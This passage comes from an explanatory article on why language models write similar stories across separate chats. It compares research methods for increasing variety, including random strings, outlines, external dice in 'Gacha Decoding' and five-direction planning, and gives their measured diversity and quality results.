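Second stories from different chats are also fresh samples, but the model produces each one in two steps, writing a first story and then another with the first in its context. If nearly everyone gets the same first story, nearly everyone's second request has the same context.

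An app could also do the reverse, giving each user a random premise and keeping it for the whole chat. Each user would then read two similar stories, but users as a whole would read hundreds of different ones. That would suit a teacher whose thirty pupils each need one story, but not a parent who wants a new one every night.

### Second responses from separate requests

Most of the experiments on asking again followed one conversation per prompt, so they can't show whether second stories from different chats resemble one another. Perhaps nobody has yet collected second stories from many ordinary chats and compared them. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses conversations in which the user repeatedly asks "Can you suggest a different person?", but the answers are people rather than stories.

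Ibrahim, Azad and Baten (2026) ran the closest test with fiction as part of a larger experiment in *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation*. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro twelve prompts, of which four asked for stories of exactly eight sentences, five for unusual uses of everyday objects, and three for slogans. Each model first wrote 150 responses per prompt in separate requests. In each of 150 further requests, it received one of those responses, described as its own earlier work, and had to write a new one. Each of these requests contained only that one response, so the setup resembles 150 users each asking once for another response.

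The second responses were more varied than the first. The average embedding distance between two second responses was about 0.48, compared with 0.36 for first responses. These figures combine the stories with the uses and slogans, so the increase for stories alone may be larger or smaller.

In another version, all 150 requests contained the same three earlier responses, which the researchers had chosen to represent the whole set. The average distance was almost the same, at 0.47, but the new responses were less evenly spread over groups of related ideas. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly even spread, they scored 0.52, compared with 0.62 when each request contained its own first response and 0.40 for the first responses. This may be because many of the new responses avoided the same three ideas by turning to the same alternative.

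These results don't rule out the three-plot example. There, too, the second stories vary more than the first, which are all about a lighthouse.

### Standing out from stories the model can't see

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly wanted to find out whether a model could avoid common responses without being shown any. Their ordinary prompt already asked for something novel and appropriate. A second version added that the response should "stand out from other responses that might be generated" for the same task.

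They also tried dividing up the possibilities in advance. In a single planning request, they asked the model for five broad directions a response could take, and a program then assigned each direction to 30 of the 150 requests. The table shows how much each method increased the average distance between responses, compared with the ordinary prompt. All three methods include the instruction to stand out. The last row gives the best result among the versions that showed the model other requests' responses along with its own.

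| Method | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Tokens used by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.04 | 1.1 times |
| Five directions | +0.25 | +0.13 | +0.17 | 1.6 times |
| Earlier responses shown | +0.21 | +0.13 | +0.17 | 3.7 times |

Dividing up the directions therefore worked at least as well as showing the model earlier responses and cost less than half as much. The instruction alone had a small effect but cost almost nothing. It also raised automatic quality scores by 0.25 to 0.38 standard deviations, though no readers judged the results.

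It took an average of 7.4 responses with the five directions, and 17.9 with the instruction alone, to match the spread of ideas in all 150 ordinary responses. But the instruction was less reliable than its average suggests. In 525 of 2,700 resampled sets, even all 150 responses written with the instruction alone didn't match that spread. For some combinations of model and task, the instruction probably narrowed the range of ideas.

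When every request contains the same instruction, the model can replace one favourite with another, as with NoveltyBench's standing request for unique answers. The five directions avoid this problem by putting different text into different requests. The researchers' program used the directions in rotation, but a thousand strangers' separate chats would need some way to assign them. If each user asked for five directions and let the model choose, many would probably end up with the same one.

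### Why an instruction can't replace a random draw

Let x be the prompt, including any instruction that never changes, and let z be text that differs from chat to chat, such as a randomly chosen setting. The story is then a draw from p(story | x, z). A model that always gave the same reply to the same input would produce the same story in every chat from x alone, but could produce up to twenty different stories with twenty different values of z.

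Zhang, Xin and Zhong (2026), in *Where You Inject Diversity Matters*, describe this with entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + H(Y | X, Z)

Here X is the prompt, Y the output and Z the varying text. The left side is the total variety of the outputs. The first term on the right is the part that comes from Z, and the second is what remains when Z stays fixed. Dividing the first term by the entropy of Z gives the transmission score, the share of the variety in Z that reaches the output.

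If a program rolls an eight-sided die to choose a genre, Z has 3 bits of entropy. If a reader can always tell from the story which genre came up, all 3 bits have reached the story, and the score is 1. If the model ignores the genre, the score is 0. A source of randomness is therefore useful only if it varies and the model acts on it.

### Random strings

A model can also produce its own random input. In *String Seed of Thought* (Misaki and Akiba, 2025), the prompt tells the model to write a random-looking string, use it to make any open choices, and then answer. Suppose the model has five settings to choose from and writes the string "k7Q". The standard character codes (107, 55 and 81) add up to 243, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, so the model takes setting 3. On creative prompts, models more often wrote a template and used the string several times to fill in the template's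 parts.

The randomness still comes from ordinary token sampling. But a model that strongly favors lighthouses may not favor any particular next character in a meaningless string, so the characters can vary more. They still aren't perfectly random. Of 1,000 strings that the model QwQ-32B wrote for a coin-flip task, 947 began with the digit 7. Using the whole string, as in the example, reduces the effect of such biases.

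Misaki and Akiba tested the method on NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts, taking eight separate answers to each from DeepSeek-R1. The model gave an average of 6.19 different answers with the string, compared with 4.70 with only an instruction to try to answer differently each time. On the creative prompts, the figures were 5.90 and 4.60.

The results for stories are much weaker. Zhang, Xin and Zhong collected 20 stories for each of 100 Reddit prompts, and GPT-5.3 rated how different each pair of stories was, from 1 to 10. They compared the string method with plain requests and with their own method, in which the model lists 20 short outlines and then writes a story from each outline in a separate request.

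| Model | Plain requests | String | Outlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 5.0 | 3.6 | 8.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 8.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.9 | 2.1 | 6.5 |

The string made stories less varied with two models and more varied with the other two, while the outlines helped all four. Geng and colleagues, who supplied the string from a program, also found little effect on stories. Misaki and Akiba report that supplied strings work less well than those a model writes itself, but this doesn't explain the results in the table, because those models wrote their own strings.

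A more likely explanation is that the strings have nothing to do with stories. A 24-character string drawn from Geng and colleagues' character set has about 150 bits of entropy, fifty times as much as a roll of an eight-sided die. But a lighthouse story fits one string as well as another, so the model has to invent a connection and then stick to it. On general questions, Zhang, Xin and Zhong measured transmission scores of at most 0.006 for strings and between 0.46 and 0.55 for their two outline-based methods. They used Qwen3-4B, a small model, and Misaki and Akiba warn that small models may fail to carry out the string method.

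The outlines consist of keywords for tone, format, perspective and focus, so some of the improvement is in style. When GPT-5.3 condensed each story into a new short outline, the embedding distance between these new outlines was still about a quarter higher with the researchers' method for DeepSeek-V3.2, and twice as high for Qwen3-4B.

Random words in a prompt may increase variety even when they have nothing to do with the request. In *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, Agrawal and Goyal (2026) put an unrelated word before requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors". Across 100 lists, the median number of different items rose from 16 to 18 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 18 to 35 for the small Gemma 3 4B. Agrawal and Goyal leave stories to future work.

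### Planning a story with dice

Gacha Decoding, the method that Geng and colleagues propose, applies randomness to the story's main choices. The name comes from Japanese vending machines that dispense a random toy. For fiction, it works as follows:

1. The model lists up to four decisions that the prompt leaves open, such as the setting or the main character, without making them.
2. For the first decision, it lists at least 32 options.
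3. A program picks one at random, with equal chances.
4. The model lists options for the next decision that fit the choices so far, and the program picks again, until all the decisions are made.
5. The model lists eight overall approaches to the story, and the program picks one.
6. In a new request, the model writes the story from the original prompt and the chosen plan.

The order matters because each choice changes the later lists. If the program picks ancient Rome, the next list may include gladiators and senate conspiracies, which the model might never suggest if no setting had been chosen. Four lists of 32 and one of eight allow more than eight million paths (32⁴ × 8), although many would lead to similar stories.

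Geng and colleagues tested the method on 50 story requests from real conversations with ChatGPT. They collected 256 stories per request from each of the two commercial models in the table. Diversity is the effective number of different stories among those that pass the quality threshold, averaged over eight features. Quality is the average score, out of 20, that an automated judge gave all the stories.

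| Method | Opus 4.8, diversity | Opus 4.8, quality | GPT-5.5, diversity | GPT-5.5, quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate requests | 5.5 | 15.2 | 5.3 | 15.5 |
| Plain lists | 5.7 | 11.8 | 6.6 | 13.7 |
| Verbalized sampling | 6.9 | 14.1 | 8.2 | 15.6 |
| Supplied random string | 6.1 | 16.5 | 5.1 | 15.7 |
| Random persona | 8.4 | 15.7 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Gacha Decoding | 11.8 | 17.3 | 11.1 | 17.5 |

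Gacha Decoding roughly doubled the diversity of separate requests and had the highest quality. It also doubled diversity with two open models, though with one of them, Inkling, average quality fell from 17.0 to 16.0.

Gacha Decoding's lead over plain lists depends heavily on the quality threshold. Without it, Opus 4.8 scored 11.9 with Gacha Decoding and 9.7 with lists. The eight features also include tone, imagery and narrator, so twice the diversity doesn't mean twice as many plots. In one example, a request for a horror story set in a Singapore apartment block, only Gacha Decoding produced second-person stories, which are new in form but not necessarily in plot.

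The dice account for much of the improvement. In a smaller test with 128 stories per request, Opus 4.8 scored 10.1 with the full method but only 6.8 when it made the "random" choices from its own lists. The model tended to pick options near the middle, so a user who wants a random premise should draw it outside the model. Listing complete plans and drawing one at random scored 8.2, so choosing step by step helped too.

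The variety comes from the dice, so the method hardly needs random token sampling. When the researchers always took the most probable token, the diversity of stories from three open models fell by only 3% to 10%.

### What each method needs

The methods differ in how many extra requests they take, and in whether one chat has to know anything about the others.

| Method | Extra requests to the model | Information about other chats | What differs between chats |
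|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to stand out | None | None | Only the random draws of tokens |
| Five directions | One for the whole set | Whose turn it is, unless a die decides | The direction |
| Earlier responses shown | At least one per story | None if each chat uses only its own | The earlier responses |
| String written by the model | None, but a longer reply | None | The string |
| Random persona | None | None | The persona, from a long list |
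| Outlines | One for the whole set | Which outlines are taken | The outline |
| Gacha Decoding | Six per story | None | The results of the dice |

A random draw can replace a shared record, but it allows some repeats. If 20 users each draw one of 20 outlines at random, they will use 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 12.8, different outlines on average. A program that crosses off each outline after using it will use all 20. With millions of possible plans, exact repeats are so rare that a shared record adds almost nothing, though it could still help catch different plans that lead to the same plot.

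Developers who generate many texts can combine verbalized sampling with a record of earlier outputs. *A Harness for Synthesizing Diverse Naturalistic Full-Duplex Conversations* (2026) uses verbalized sampling to vary the dialogues within one request, and a shared memory to keep later requests away from structures and subjects already covered. Speculative naming uses a simpler record, a running count of characters' names. Keeping such a record requires access to all the outputs, which a developer has but a person using a chatbot doesn't.

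A user can keep a one-line summary of each of their stories and paste the summaries into a new chat. They can also ask for 20 premises, pick one with a random number generator and start a new chat with it. This takes only one extra request, and the new chat contains no earlier story for the model to imitate. If thousands of people asked for such lists, though, each list would be generated separately, and many would probably include a lighthouse.
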